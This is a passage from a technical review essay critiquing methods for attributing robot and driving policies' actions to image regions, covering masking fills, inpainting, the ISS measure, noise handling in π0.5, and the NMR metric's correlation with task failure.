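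Filling the background with black lowered the three policies' scores by 25 to 30 points, while a mosaic lowered them by only 3 to 8. Shi and colleagues conclude that the policies use the broader layout of the scene. They may be right, since a mosaic preserves the layout and black destroys it, but black also darkens most of the image, which might disrupt a policy that doesn't use the layout. Neither fill tests for a spurious cue such as the colour of the wall, because the mosaic keeps the colour and black removes it along with everything else in the background. Repainting the background in other plausible colours would be a better test.

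Some conclusions hold with all three fills. Hiding the target affects π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT most, hiding the gripper barely affects OpenVLA-OFT, and hiding the arm behind the gripper barely affects π0.5. Other conclusions depend on the fill. The claim that π0.5 relies heavily on seeing the gripper holds only with background colour. Hiding the gripper affects OpenVLA more than hiding the target does with background colour and mosaic, but less with black. The sizes of the drops are even less reliable, since hiding the target lowers π0.5's performance by 76 points with one fill and 29 with another.

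### Erasing cars from photographs

Generated inpainting should avoid the obvious strangeness of paint and blocks. Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, used it on Alpamayo 1, an NVIDIA VLA that plans a car's path from camera images. Their method, Counterfactual Vision Action Analysis (CVAA), used one frame with many objects from each of 210 scenes in nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives in Boston and Singapore. Software outlined every object, and a Google image generator removed them one at a time, filling each gap with plausible background.

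The model produces several random candidate paths for each image. Panda and colleagues average them into one path and measure how far that path moves when an object disappears:

$$\mathrm{AD} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl\lVert \bar p_t^{\,\text{edited}} - \bar p_t^{\,\text{original}} \bigr\rVert ,$$

where $\bar p_t$ is the average planned position at time step $t$. AD, the average deviation, is a distance in metres. A second measure, the final deviation, compares only the end points.

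Buses had the largest mean AD, at 0.66 metres, followed by fire hydrants (0.54, from only 17 examples), trucks (0.51), traffic lights (0.48), people (0.46) and cars (0.35). The paper's main text still has the placeholder "X, Y m" where the figure for buses belongs, so it may not be a finished version. Traffic lights are small but rank above cars, which suggests that the method detects more than the size of the edit. Removing a red light moved the path by 0.76 metres on average and removing a green one by 0.23, although the software could identify the colour of only 119 of the 531 lights. Some results were harder to explain, such as a scene in which the most influential object was a tennis racket.

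Object size is still a problem, since the top-ranked objects covered 38,706 pixels on average and the second-ranked ones 13,932. Large vehicles matter on the road, but removing one also fills a large area of the image with invented scenery. Panda and colleagues argue that because the inpainting is realistic, any change can be attributed to the missing object and not to the editing. They don't report a control edit that would test this, such as regenerating an equally large stretch of empty road.

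Two other findings could also come from noise. Removing an object brought the model's best path closer to the human driver's in 49.3% of cases. Panda and colleagues take this as a sign that the model responds to the scene as a whole, but one would expect the same result if the edits pushed the path in arbitrary directions. Across three runs with different random seeds, only 5.7% of objects kept the same rank, and they conclude that the model rarely relies on a single object. But the network and the images were the same in all three runs, so the changes in rank must come from the random sampling of paths. These changes are a reason to draw more samples, and they show little about how the model uses objects.

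Even the unedited images were unusual inputs, because Panda and colleagues set every camera except the front one to zero and gave the model a single still image. They also compared the image encoder's output at the removed object's position before and after the edit, using one minus the cosine similarity. The values were negative and about $10^{-7}$ in size, which they interpret as the inpainted region being more self-consistent than the original. However, one minus a cosine can't be negative, so these values are rounding error. Something probably went wrong in the comparison, since values this close to zero would mean that the encoder's output didn't change where a bus had been removed.

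Inpainting can also leave evidence of the object outside the mask. For *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026), five people rated the output of three object-removal methods on a five-point scale. ObjectClear, which can edit beyond the mask to remove an object's shadow, reflection or glare, averaged 4.61, against 3.40 and 3.65 for the other two. For removing those effects, it scored 4.67, against 3.21 and 3.44. Manalu and colleagues then checked the edited images and discarded those with remaining traces, such as the red glare of a removed car's taillights, which might well make a driving policy brake.

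The driving models in this study also write out their reasoning. After the screening, none of the text treated the removed object as still present, so the edits worked as removals at least for the text. This is weak evidence about the planned path, because Alpamayo-1.5's steering matched the side announced in its text in only 71 of 155 cases. Human ratings are also limited evidence, because image classifiers can fail badly after changes that look minor to people, as Janzing and colleagues point out. An edit that looks real to five raters may therefore still disturb a network.

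### Removing the object itself

The most direct way to settle the dispute is to take the object away and photograph the scene again. Let $x$ be the original image, $x^{r}$ the image with the object hidden by replacement $r$, and $x^{\circ}$ the image with the object really gone. With the policy's random noise held fixed,

$$\pi(x^{r}) - \pi(x) = \underbrace{\bigl[\pi(x^{\circ}) - \pi(x)\bigr]}_{\text{object absent}} + \underbrace{\bigl[\pi(x^{r}) - \pi(x^{\circ})\bigr]}_{\text{error from the edit}} .$$

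The left side is what masking measures. The first bracket is the effect of the object's absence, and the second is the effect of the edit itself, which the objection is about. A researcher could compute the second bracket for each type of replacement, such as blur, black or inpainting, and use the one that makes it smallest. If it is small compared with the first bracket, the masked image is a fair substitute for real removal. If the two are about the same size, much of the attribution may be a reaction to the edit.

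With a real robot, the camera and lighting must stay the same between the two photographs. A second photograph with nothing removed would show how much the action varies even when the scene is unchanged. The comparison is much easier in a simulator, which can render the same scene without the object. Suh and colleagues' renderings and their control already provide such images. Running Shi and colleagues' three replacements on the same policy and frames would complete the test.

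Physical removal works best for distractors, such as a bowl beside the cup. A robot can't pick up a cup without its gripper, so only a simulator can hide the gripper this way and still let the robot do the task. A shadow is difficult to remove because moving the lamp changes the rest of the image too. A wall can't be absent, so the researcher has to choose which other walls to compare it with. In a full rollout, removing a bowl may also clear the arm's path, so the robot might succeed for a reason unrelated to vision. Comparing the action chunks from a single inference avoids this problem.

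## Measuring how much an action has changed

To compare two action chunks, a researcher has to reduce many numbers to one. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a chunk holds 16 actions of eight numbers each (seven joint angles and a gripper command). Comparing the chunk from the original image with the chunk from a masked one therefore gives 128 differences, which ISS squares and adds up.

Another rule could rank the same regions in the opposite order. Suppose that hiding the cup turns each of the seven joints by 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), while hiding the jar lid only switches the gripper command from 1 (open) to 0 (closed). For a single action, the sum of squares is 0.07 for the cup and 1 for the lid, so the lid ranks first. A researcher who measured how far the robot's hand moves would rank the cup first, because closing the gripper leaves the hand where it is.

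### Why square the difference?

The formal definition of ISS uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions over actions, this is the average log ratio of an action's probability under the first to its probability under the second, taken over actions drawn from the first. Zhang and colleagues replace it with the squared difference. They justify this by assuming that the policy's actions follow a Gaussian (a bell curve) with the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every dimension and for every image.

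Let $P$ be the distribution of actions for the original image, with mean $\mu$, and $Q$ the distribution for the masked image, with mean $\tilde\mu$. For an action $a$, the log ratio is

$$\log\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)} = \frac{\lVert a-\tilde\mu\rVert^2 - \lVert a-\mu\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Now average over actions drawn from $P$. The deviation $a-\mu$ has mean zero, so $\mathbb{E}\lVert a-\tilde\mu\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert a-\mu\rVert^2 + \lVert\mu-\tilde\mu\rVert^2$. The first term on the right cancels, which leaves

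$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \frac{\lVert \mu-\tilde\mu\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Since $\sigma$ is the same for every mask, the squared difference of means ranks masks in the same order as KL divergence. The two rankings can differ if $\sigma$ varies. For example, if hiding the cup makes the policy less certain, so that $\sigma$ doubles while the mean does not change, the difference of means is zero but the divergence is 0.32 per dimension.

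Zhang and colleagues describe the fixed Gaussian as an assumption adopted in VLA training. It suits a network that learns to output a single action by minimizing squared error. π0.5 is also trained to minimize a squared error, but this is its error in predicting the direction from noise to action. The ten denoising steps that use these predictions can turn Gaussian noise into two or more separate clusters of actions.

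KL divergence isn't an ideal standard either, because it ignores how far apart the bins are. OpenVLA outputs a probability for each of its 256 bins, so a researcher can compute the divergence for each token directly. Say the policy puts 98% of its probability on one bin and spreads the rest evenly. The divergence is 9.24 whether a mask moves that 98% to the neighbouring bin or to the far end of the range. The squared difference at least grows with the size of the movement.

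### Left, right or straight ahead

For example, a policy might steer around an obstacle by passing on the left (−1) or the right (+1) with equal chance, so its mean action is 0. One mask has no effect on the policy. Another hides the obstacle, so the policy always drives straight ahead (0) and hits it. The table shows the expected score of each mask under three versions of the squared difference.

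| Effect of the mask | Between the means | Between independent draws | Between draws with the same noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Robot drives straight ahead | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The means are equal in both cases, so the first version does not detect the collision. Panda and colleagues' measure for driving policies has this weakness because it averages the candidate paths into one before comparing.

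The second version is worse. Two independent draws from the unmasked policy agree half the time (a squared difference of 0) and disagree half the time (a squared difference of 4), so they differ by 2 on average although nobody has hidden anything. A draw from the unmasked policy always differs from 0 by exactly 1. The harmless mask therefore scores twice as high as the dangerous one. In general,

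$$\mathbb{E}\lVert \hat a - a^*\rVert^2 = \lVert\tilde\mu-\mu\rVert^2 + V + \tilde V,$$

where $a^*$ and $\hat a$ are independent draws from the unmasked and masked policies, and $V$ and $\tilde V$ are the total variances of the two policies' actions. Only the first term is the quantity in the Gaussian derivation.

### Fresh noise in π0.5

π0.5 starts every inference from random noise, so both problems can arise. The ISS pseudocode runs the policy once on the original images and compares every masked run with that one reference action. If each run draws its own noise, every score includes the two variances, and an unusual reference can reverse the ranking. Suppose the policy passes on the left 90% of the time, but the reference run happens to go right. A mask that does nothing then scores 3.6 on average, while a mask that makes the policy always go right scores 0.

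Masking changed π0.5's actions more on unfamiliar tasks than on familiar ones. If the noise varied between runs, some of that gap could come from π0.5 producing more varied actions on unfamiliar tasks, with or without masks. The result otherwise looks solid.

Zhang and colleagues don't say, in the paper or on the project page, whether they fixed the noise. They fine-tuned pi05_base, a checkpoint available in *openpi*, Physical Intelligence's public collection of models and code. The example inference call in *openpi* passes the policy only an observation and an instruction, so a researcher who wants fixed noise has to set it up. Resetting the random seed before each call isn't enough when masked images run in batches, because the usual sampling code draws separate noise for every image in a batch.

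One could settle the question by running the released ISS code with masks that hide nothing and checking the squared changes before the code averages them. If the noise is fixed, they should all be zero, apart from rounding error. Anything larger is variation that the method would otherwise attribute to image regions.

### What fixed noise leaves out

Holding the noise fixed gives the right answer in the table's last column. *ActGaze* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this when masking regions to find where a policy should attend, and Xu and colleagues do it when comparing cameras. But one noise vector produces only one of the actions the policy might have taken.

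A single fixed noise vector can give a poor sample of a policy's behaviour. In *You've Got a Golden Ticket*, Patil, Biza and colleagues tested a diffusion policy, which turns random noise into actions, on picking up a cube. With fresh noise at each inference, the policy succeeded in 40 of 50 attempts. With one noise vector reused throughout, it succeeded in 49 of 50, and with another, 2 of 50. An attribution map computed using only the last of these vectors would describe a robot that almost always fails to pick up the cube.

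The remedy is to use several noise vectors and compare each masked run with an unmasked run that started from the same noise. This adds little computation. With 100 masks and ten noise vectors, each shared by ten masks, the procedure needs 110 runs instead of 101. Reporting how much the maps differ between noise vectors would also help.

Even then, the score measures changes in individual actions, not in the policy's overall distribution of actions. A mask might make every noise vector that used to send the robot left send it right, and vice versa. The squared change would be 4 every time, although the robot would still pass on each side half the time. Detecting a change in the distribution requires comparing a collection of actions drawn from the original image with one drawn from the masked image. The energy distance does this by taking twice the average distance between the collections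 and subtracting the average distance within each. It is 0 for this swap and 1 for the mask that sends the robot into the obstacle. Its drawback is that it needs many draws for every mask.

### One dominant way of acting

Zhang and colleagues restrict their method to policies that concentrate on one dominant course of action. They acknowledge that when several courses are possible, averaging can merge their separate effects and invalidate the attribution, and they suggest extending ISS to treat each course separately.

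They illustrate the single-course case with plots that combine the hand's paths from all episodes of four AGNOSTOS tasks. These plots can't show whether the policy branches, because the objects start in different places in each episode. One could test for branching by running the policy repeatedly on one image with different noise and checking whether the action chunks fall into separate groups.

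The restriction also has to hold for the masked images, which is a stronger requirement. When the image shows which of two cups is red, the policy may have only one sensible action, but with the colours blurred it may reach for either. Unfamiliar tasks are also likely to cause branching, and Zhang and colleagues most want to explain failures on those tasks.

### Joint angles, gripper commands and millimetres

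When the variances differ between dimensions, but are still the same for every image and the dimensions vary independently, the KL divergence becomes

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac12\sum_j \left(\frac{\mu_j-\tilde\mu_j}{\sigma_j}\right)^2 .$$

Each difference should therefore be divided by that dimension's spread. Zhang and colleagues say that whitening the actions justifies treating the dimensions alike. Whitening rescales and recombines the dimensions so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. But it equalizes the variance over the whole dataset, while $\sigma_j$ is the policy's spread for a single image. A joint's angle can vary widely over a dataset even if each image determines it to within a degree.

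openpi normalizes each dimension separately, which is simpler than whitening and leaves joints that tend to move together correlated. Physical Intelligence also warns that a rarely used dimension can have such a small recorded range that its values become huge after normalization. In an attribution, a tiny movement in that dimension could outweigh a large movement of the arm.

Joint angles are also an awkward measure of movement. If the hand is 60 centimetres from the shoulder, turning the shoulder by 0.05 radians moves the hand 3 centimetres, while the same turn at the last wrist joint mostly rotates the gripper. The Franka Panda arm in Zhang and colleagues' experiments has seven joints, so it can swing its elbow while the hand stays still. A better report would use the arm's geometry to convert the angles into hand position and orientation, give the changes in centimetres and degrees, and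 list the gripper command separately.

Averaging over a chunk hides when the change happens. If a mask makes the gripper close two steps late (a tenth of a second at 20 commands per second), two of the 16 gripper commands differ by 1, and the average squared change per action is 0.125. Turning all seven joints by about 8 degrees throughout the chunk gives the same score. The average also includes changes to the last eight actions, which the robot never executes because it runs the policy again after the first eight. Comparing only the executed actions would avoid counting those changes.

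A small error near an object can matter far more than a large one elsewhere. One of Zhu and colleagues' tasks is to push a 4.6-millimetre hose into a 5.0-millimetre opening, which leaves 0.2 millimetres on each side. An error of half a millimetre there may ruin the insertion, while an error of 1 centimetre in open space may do no harm. The squared measure gives the larger error 400 times the weight. An attribution map averaged over an episode can therefore mostly reflect the stretches in which precision doesn't matter.

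Scaling the scores within each frame before averaging keeps frames with large movements from dominating the result. NMR already avoids this problem because it calculates its share frame by frame, but it gives the moment of insertion the same weight as any other moment. To find out which small changes make the robot fail, a researcher still has to run it and measure its success rate.

### Squared change or a rise in training loss?

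Zhu and colleagues use a different measure, the rise in the policy's training loss when they hide a region. For a squared-error loss, let $f$ be the prediction from the original image, $\tilde f$ the prediction from the masked one, and $y$ the target from the demonstration. Then

$$\lVert\tilde f-y\rVert^2-\lVert f-y\rVert^2 = \lVert\tilde f-f\rVert^2 + 2(\tilde f-f)\cdot(f-y).$$

The two measures provably agree on average for ideal predictors, one with access to the region and one without. An ideal predictor's remaining error $f-y$ is unrelated to anything in its input, so the last term averages to zero. For these predictors, hiding information never lowers the expected loss.

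A real policy can make systematic errors, and a search for spurious cues is meant to find them. In the earlier example, where blurring the moved bowl brings the gripper back to the cup, the squared change is 100 but the last term is −200, so the loss falls by 100. A researcher who looks only for regions that raise the loss will miss the bowl.

For π0.5, the loss also depends on how much noise training has mixed into the demonstrated action. The earlier policy that passes an obstacle on either side shows this, assuming that the network predicts as well as possible with and without the mask, and that the masked version predicts as if the robot will drive straight ahead. When the input is pure noise ($\tau=0$), both versions can only predict the average action, 0, so both have a loss of 1 and the dangerous mask does not raise it. At $\tau=0.9$, the blend is nine tenths demonstrated action, so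 the unmasked network can infer which side the demonstrator chose, and its loss is close to zero. The masked version treats the sideways movement as noise, and its loss is 100.

The loss can therefore detect a danger that comparing means misses, as long as the sample includes blends with less noise. Zhu and colleagues use the same noise and blend for the original and masked images, which makes each comparison fair. The same mask can still get very different scores from different blends.

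The loss takes less computation because it needs one pass through the action part of the network instead of ten. But it needs a demonstrated action, which a failed rollout lacks. The loss suits Zhu and colleagues' purpose of finding the regions that help a policy reproduce demonstrations. The squared change with shared noise is better for finding what drives a policy's actions, including its mistakes.

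## Whether reliance on irrelevant regions predicts failure

An attribution map doesn't show by itself whether a policy will fail. A policy can react strongly to a wall and still put the cup in the sink, as long as the wall looks the way it did in training. Zhang and colleagues tested the connection on π0.5 and found that it failed more often on tasks where more of the highest-scoring parts of the image were irrelevant. The meaning of this result depends on how they decide which parts are irrelevant and how they reduce a map to one number.

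### Robot, task objects and everything else

Their three groups of regions are the robot's arm and gripper, the task objects with the surfaces that hold them (the support regions), and the nuisance regions, which include distractor objects as well as walls and reflections. They justify this division with the Markov blanket, a concept from the theory of Bayesian networks. The Markov blanket of a variable is the smallest set of other variables that, once known, makes all the rest useless for predicting it. Zhang and colleagues state that the robot and support regions together are the Markov blanket of the expert's action:

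$$\pi^*(a \mid X_{\Omega}) = \pi^*(a \mid X_{act}, X_{sup}),$$

where $\pi^*$ is the expert policy and $X_\Omega$ is the whole image. In words: if you can see the robot and the task's objects, the rest of the image tells you nothing more about what the expert will do. They call any dependence on the rest a "causal hallucination".

The paper gives a rationale for this equation but no proof, so it is best to treat it as an assumption. The two regions together usually aren't the smallest sufficient set. For example, if two cameras show the cup equally well, one view is enough. This doesn't matter much, because NMR only requires the nuisance regions to be useless.

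A more serious problem is that the equation can hold for the objects but not for their images. An expert who knows exactly where the cup is gains nothing from looking at the wall, but a policy has only pixels. If those pixels leave the cup's position uncertain, other parts of the image can help.

Suppose a policy can estimate a gripper's height from the gripper's appearance with a typical error of 2 centimetres, and from its shadow on the table with an independent error of the same size. Averaging the two estimates reduces the error to about 1.4 centimetres, so the policy that best imitates the expert gives the shadow half the weight. Relying on the shadow is therefore sensible while the lamp stays in place, but risky if somebody moves it. If the height estimated from the shadow is then 6 centimetres too great, the policy's combined estimate will be 3 centimetres off.

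Zhang and colleagues count shadows as nuisance cues, but their masks probably don't treat them that way. A simulator normally labels each pixel by the object it shows, so a shadow on the table would get the table's label and count as part of a support region.

A wall can help a policy work out where the camera is. Let $c$ be the cup's position along the table and $s$ a small sideways shift of the camera. The cup then appears at $c - s$ in the image, and a mark on the wall moves by $-s$ from its usual place. Subtracting the mark's movement from the cup's apparent position gives $c$, whatever the shift. A policy that ignores the wall will miss the cup by $s$, unless something else in view, such as the robot's base, gives it the same information. Yet the policy that uses the wall gets the worse NMR. Shi and colleagues similarly attribute the drop in success when they blacked out the background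 to the policies' use of the scene's layout.

The equation can fail even when the policy has the exact position of every object. If a bowl is between the gripper and the cup, an expert steers around it, so the expert's action depends on a distractor. Defining nuisance regions as whatever the expert ignores would make the equation true by definition, but a list of object names would no longer be enough to draw the mask, because the bowl matters only until the arm has passed it.

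A low NMR isn't always good either. A policy that replays a memorized movement and looks only at its own arm to track progress depends on no nuisance region, but it would miss any cup that had moved. Because the table counts as support, a policy that finds the cup by a scratch on the table would also have a low NMR.

### Three formulas under one name

NMR is defined as

$$\mathrm{NMR}@k = \mathbb{E}_{X}\left[\frac{\bigl|\mathcal{H}^{(k)}(X) \cap \Omega_{nuis}\bigr|}{\bigl|\mathcal{H}^{(k)}(X)\bigr|}\right],$$

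where $\mathcal{H}^{(k)}(X)$ is the set of highest-scoring regions in image $X$, $\Omega_{nuis}$ is the nuisance part of the image, and the bars count regions. Zhang and colleagues say that a good policy should score close to 0.

The paper contains three versions of this measure. The table applies them to the earlier example, in which random masks gave the gripper a score of 5, the cup 4 and the wall 3, although hiding the wall changed nothing. The three regions are the same size here, and $k$ is 10.

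| Where the version appears | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Formal definition | Nuisance share of the regions that make up the top 10% of the total score | 0% |
| Appendix on the correlation, and project page | Nuisance share of the top 10% of pixels | 0% |
| Appendix on computing the maps | Share of the total score that lies in nuisance regions | 25% |

Only the last version counts the wall's score. The other two look only at the top of the ranking, where the gripper is.

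The pixel version has a different problem because it always selects the top-scoring 10% of the image. Each cell of the 7×7 grid covers about 2%, so the top 10% is about five cells. Suppose that only the gripper's cell matters and that nuisance regions cover 60% of the rest of the image. Ignoring the smoothing between cells, the other four selected cells scored high by chance. The expected NMR is then $0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.48$, even though the policy relies only on the gripper. The formal definition gives about the same result unless one first subtracts the baseline that random masks give every cell.

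The cells are also larger than many objects. If a jar lid fills 40% of its cell and a wall fills the rest, the whole cell gets the lid's score, and 60% of it counts as nuisance.

All three versions are ratios, so multiplying every score in a map by 100 leaves NMR unchanged. A policy that barely reacts to anything can have the same NMR as one that misses the cup whenever the wall is blurred.

NMR also depends on a mask that labels every pixel. Zhang and colleagues got exact labels for each frame and camera by replaying all the episodes in the simulator. On a real robot, a segmentation model has to draw the mask, and they warn that its errors carry over directly into NMR. If the segmentation model mistakes a fifth of the gripper for background, a policy that depends only on the gripper, and equally on every part of it, gets an NMR of 0.2. Segmentation models probably make more mistakes on unfamiliar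 objects, where policies also tend to fail, so mask errors alone could make NMR correlate with failure.

### Forty-one tasks and a correlation of −0.77

The test used AGNOSTOS, the benchmark introduced in *Exploring the Limits of Vision-Language-Action Manipulations in Cross-task Generalization* (2025). Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 200 demonstrations of each of the 18 training tasks. Training was short, at 1,000 steps with 64 examples each, and took about two hours on one GPU. They then ran the policy on those tasks and 23 unseen ones, with 25 trials per task for each of five random seeds, or 5,125 rollouts in all.

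| Tasks | Number | Average success | Lowest and highest task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 18 | 59.07% | 0% and 100% |
| Unseen, Level 1 (some shared objects or movements) | 13 | 28.74% | 0% and 58.4% |
| Unseen, Level 2 (none shared) | 10 | 16.96% | 0% and 98.4% |

(The individual results for the seen tasks average 59.56%, so the published 59.07% seems to contain a small arithmetic slip.)

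They paired the success rate with NMR for each task and seed, which gave 205 points. They then computed the Pearson correlation, which is −1 when the points lie on a falling straight line and 0 when there is no linear relation. They tried $k$ = 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20. The correlation was strongest (−0.77) at $k = 10$, and they describe it as slightly weaker at the extremes. The appendix suggests that these figures use the pixel version of NMR.

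The correlation of −0.77 is strong and means that NMR accounts for 59% of the variation in success. Choosing the best of five cut-offs exaggerates the relationship, but probably not by much, because the top 10% of pixels includes the top 5% and makes up half of the top 20%.

The 205 points provide less evidence than 205 independent points would. In Zhang and colleagues' table of results by seed, 13 of the 18 seen tasks have the same success rate in all five seeds. This is expected for tasks at 0% or 100%, but two tasks scored exactly 28% in every seed and two scored exactly 20%. If the trials were independent, a task with a true success rate of 28% would give five identical results about once in 2,300 tries. Zhang and colleagues report that the trials were independent and used newly generated scenes, but on the seen tasks the seeds must have repeated much of the same test. Counting each task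 once leaves 41 points and a 95% confidence interval from about −0.61 to −0.87, which is still clearly below zero.

Pooling the seen and unseen tasks is another concern. π0.5 does better on tasks it has trained on, so anything that differs between the two groups will correlate with success. The published success rates show how much this could explain. A label that says only whether a task is seen or unseen accounts for a share $\eta^2 = 0.23$ of the variation in success, equivalent to a correlation of 0.48. NMR and the label together must explain at least as much as NMR alone, so

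$$\eta^2 + (1-\eta^2)\,r_w^2 \;\ge\; 0.77^2,$$

where $r_w$ is the correlation between NMR and success within the groups. This puts $r_w$ at −0.68 or stronger, so pooling can't be the main explanation.

But the correlation within the groups could come entirely from the seen tasks, which contain about two thirds of the remaining variation in success. If NMR hardly varied among the unseen tasks, a correlation of −0.84 among the seen ones would be enough to produce it. The paper claims that NMR predicts performance under distribution shift. Supporting that claim requires the correlation for the unseen tasks alone, but the paper gives only the pooled figure.

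### Other reasons for the correlation

A map of random scores has an expected NMR equal to the nuisance regions' share of the image. An NMR of 0.3 is therefore better than chance if these regions cover 60% of the image, but worse than chance if they cover 20%. The share depends on the scene and the camera. At one moment in the jar-closing task, with four different disturbances added to the nuisance regions, NMR was between 0.02 and 0.15 in the wrist view and between 0.24 and 0.56 in the front view. The wrist camera is close to the gripper and the jar, so its NMR may be low partly because nuisance regions cover little of its image. The masks could be used to correct for this, but Zhang and colleagues don't describe any correction.

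The area matters more because it is probably related to how hard a task is. π0.5 never succeeded at three of the tasks it had trained on, which were putting a ring on a peg, placing cups on a holder, and fitting shapes into a sorter. All three need precision. But it took a USB stick out of a computer in 98.4% of attempts, even though this is a Level 2 task. Without that task, the Level 2 average falls from 17.0% to 7.9%. Tasks that need precision often involve small parts, which leave more of the image, and more of each grid cell, to the nuisance regions. Such tasks could therefore have a high NMR and a low success rate even if the policy used no spurious cue.

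Unfamiliarity could also affect both numbers. Masking changed π0.5's actions about six times as much on unseen tasks as on seen ones. If the policy reacts to almost any blur on an unfamiliar task, its map becomes flatter and NMR rises towards the chance level, even if the policy relies on no particular wall or shadow. The average change in action under masking might then predict failure just as well, and it needs no segmentation mask. Zhang and colleagues don't compare the two as predictors or report how well the nuisance share of an attention map predicts success.

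It is also unclear which images they used. They describe the protocol as strictly offline and mention 575 recorded episodes of the unseen tasks, but also say they computed ISS for each seed's trials. If the maps come from the recordings, running more seeds adds little new information about NMR. If they come from the policy's own rollouts, failure may raise NMR rather than result from it. For example, a gripper that has missed the jar may end up in front of a bare wall, with few task objects in view. A fair forecast of failure would use only the first frames of each attempt, before anything has gone wrong.

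NMR could still be a useful warning sign of failure, even if reliance on nuisance regions isn't the cause. But these results don't show that making π0.5 rely less on nuisance regions would make it succeed more often.

### Comparing policies on the same task

A stronger test would compare several policies on the same task. The nuisance area, mask and required precision would then be the same for every policy, so they couldn't explain a difference in NMR or success. *VLA-GAUGE* (2026) argues more generally that researchers have to keep the goal, success criteria and motor demands as constant as possible. Success depends on perception, language, spatial reasoning and movement all at once, so without these controls a difference in success can't be attributed to any one of these abilities.

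AGNOSTOS would be a convenient place to start because it already has results for 16 models, including OpenVLA and π0, the predecessor of π0.5. None generalized effectively to the unseen tasks. When nearly every policy fails, there is little variation in success for NMR to predict, so the seen tasks with altered scenes would be more informative.

For example, a researcher could train several copies of one policy on the same task with different amounts of background variety, compute each copy's NMR in the original scene, and then repaint the wall. The researcher would test whether NMR predicts the drop in success after the repainting, because relying on a cue does no harm until the cue changes. The harm also depends on how much the cue changes. In the earlier example with the cup and the bowl, moving the bowl 1 centimetre instead of 20 would put the gripper only half a centimetre off target,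 and it might still grasp the cup.

As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a replication of the AGNOSTOS result on another manipulation policy. The closest study is *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026), in which Makowski, Gode and colleagues compared four navigation policies that follow written directions through simulated buildings. They computed ISS at 200 decision points and marked by hand the image regions that matter for the next move. They report how many of the highest-scoring pixels lie inside the marked regions, and the proportion outside is a rough equivalent of NMR.

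| Policy | Top 10% of pixels outside the marks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| AwareVLN | 45% | 58.2% |
| CorrectNav | 48% | 56.0% |
| DualVLN | 51% | 48.5% |
| NaVILA | 58% | 50.0% |

The correlation between these columns is −0.78, almost the same as in AGNOSTOS, but it is very weak evidence. With four policies, unrelated numbers would give a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, about 22% of the time. The success rates are consistent with 134 episodes per policy, so each has a standard error of about 4 points. The policies also use different cameras, so the marked area may differ between them.

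Makowski and colleagues conclude that there is no apparent correlation between sensitivity and success. Their clearest evidence comes from blurring the older images in the policy's memory. AwareVLN's actions were less sensitive to this than NaVILA's, yet when they blurred 90% of the memory, both policies lost a similar share of their successes. AwareVLN's success rate fell from 58.2% to 15.7% and NaVILA's from 50.0% to 14.2%. CorrectNav's actions changed substantially, but its success rate fell only from 56.0% to 35.8%. ISS measures the change in one decision along the correct route, but in a full attempt a policy can recover from a wrong turn by using the current image or the instruction.

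They also conclude that the policies are roughly as sensitive to irrelevant regions as to relevant ones, because only about 40 to 60% of the highest-scoring pixels lie inside the marks. This inference has the same problem with area as NMR. Of the top half of pixels, only 34 to 40% lie inside the marks, so the marks probably cover less than 40% of the image. Of the top 1%, 48 to 66% lie inside the marks, which is more than expected by chance.

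For manipulation, *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (2026) has a suitable design. It compares four robot models on the same eight tasks, with and without randomly placed irrelevant objects, so the goal stays the same while the nuisance regions change. But it measures reliance by how well attention matches human-labelled masks, and attention can fall on a region that doesn't affect the action. Computing ISS for the same models and scenes would test whether NMR predicts which of them the added objects disrupt.

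*What Would Removing This Corruption Change?* (2026) takes a more direct route to predicting failure. It estimates how much the risk of failure would fall if one removed a particular visual corruption, such as sensor noise or a changed viewpoint. These can matter a great deal: the paper cites earlier results in which OpenVLA's success rate fell from 76.5% to 19.3% with sensor noise and to 1.1% with a changed viewpoint. The same definition would work for a repainted wall:

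$$\Delta = P(\text{failure} \mid \text{new wall}) - P(\text{failure} \mid \text{original wall}).$$

Testing the policy on altered scenes measures what matters to someone about to use the robot, and it doesn't require judging which regions an expert would ignore. But it covers only the changes that researchers thought to include, whereas a map made from random masks might show that the policy depends on the wall even if no one had thought to test it with the wall repainted.

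## Testing whether an attribution is correct

An attribution map can look convincing and still mislead people about how a policy works. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) argued this about the maps researchers use to explain Atari agents. In 90 papers, they found 46 claims about agents that used maps as evidence. Researchers used the map to explain what the agent had learned in 40 of these claims, but they gave more direct evidence for only 3 of the 46. Some claims could not be tested, such as one that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy.

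### Moving the tunnel

Atrey and colleagues tested three such explanations by changing the state of the game instead of editing the pixels directly. They used Toybox, a version of the Atari games that lets a researcher set the positions of bricks and enemies and then draws a normal frame. After each change, they recomputed three kinds of map, including the blur maps of Greydanus and colleagues.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The maps were bright around a "tunnel", a gap in the wall of bricks, but the gap became dimmer when the bricks shifted left and brighter when they shifted right. This counts against a popular explanation of the maps, that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, because the gap should then stay bright wherever it is.

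In Amidar, a game like Pac-Man, the maps highlighted the displayed score. Atrey and colleagues reset the score to zero at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. These changes reduced the agent's reward by varying amounts, but the maps highlighted the score about as brightly as before. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness was only 0.04 to 0.27.

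The third explanation was that the Amidar agent watches for enemies close to it. In 1,000 frames of ordinary play, one of the five enemies tended to be brighter when it was nearer (a correlation of −0.28 with distance). But when Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies, the correlations were all between −0.06 and 0.04.

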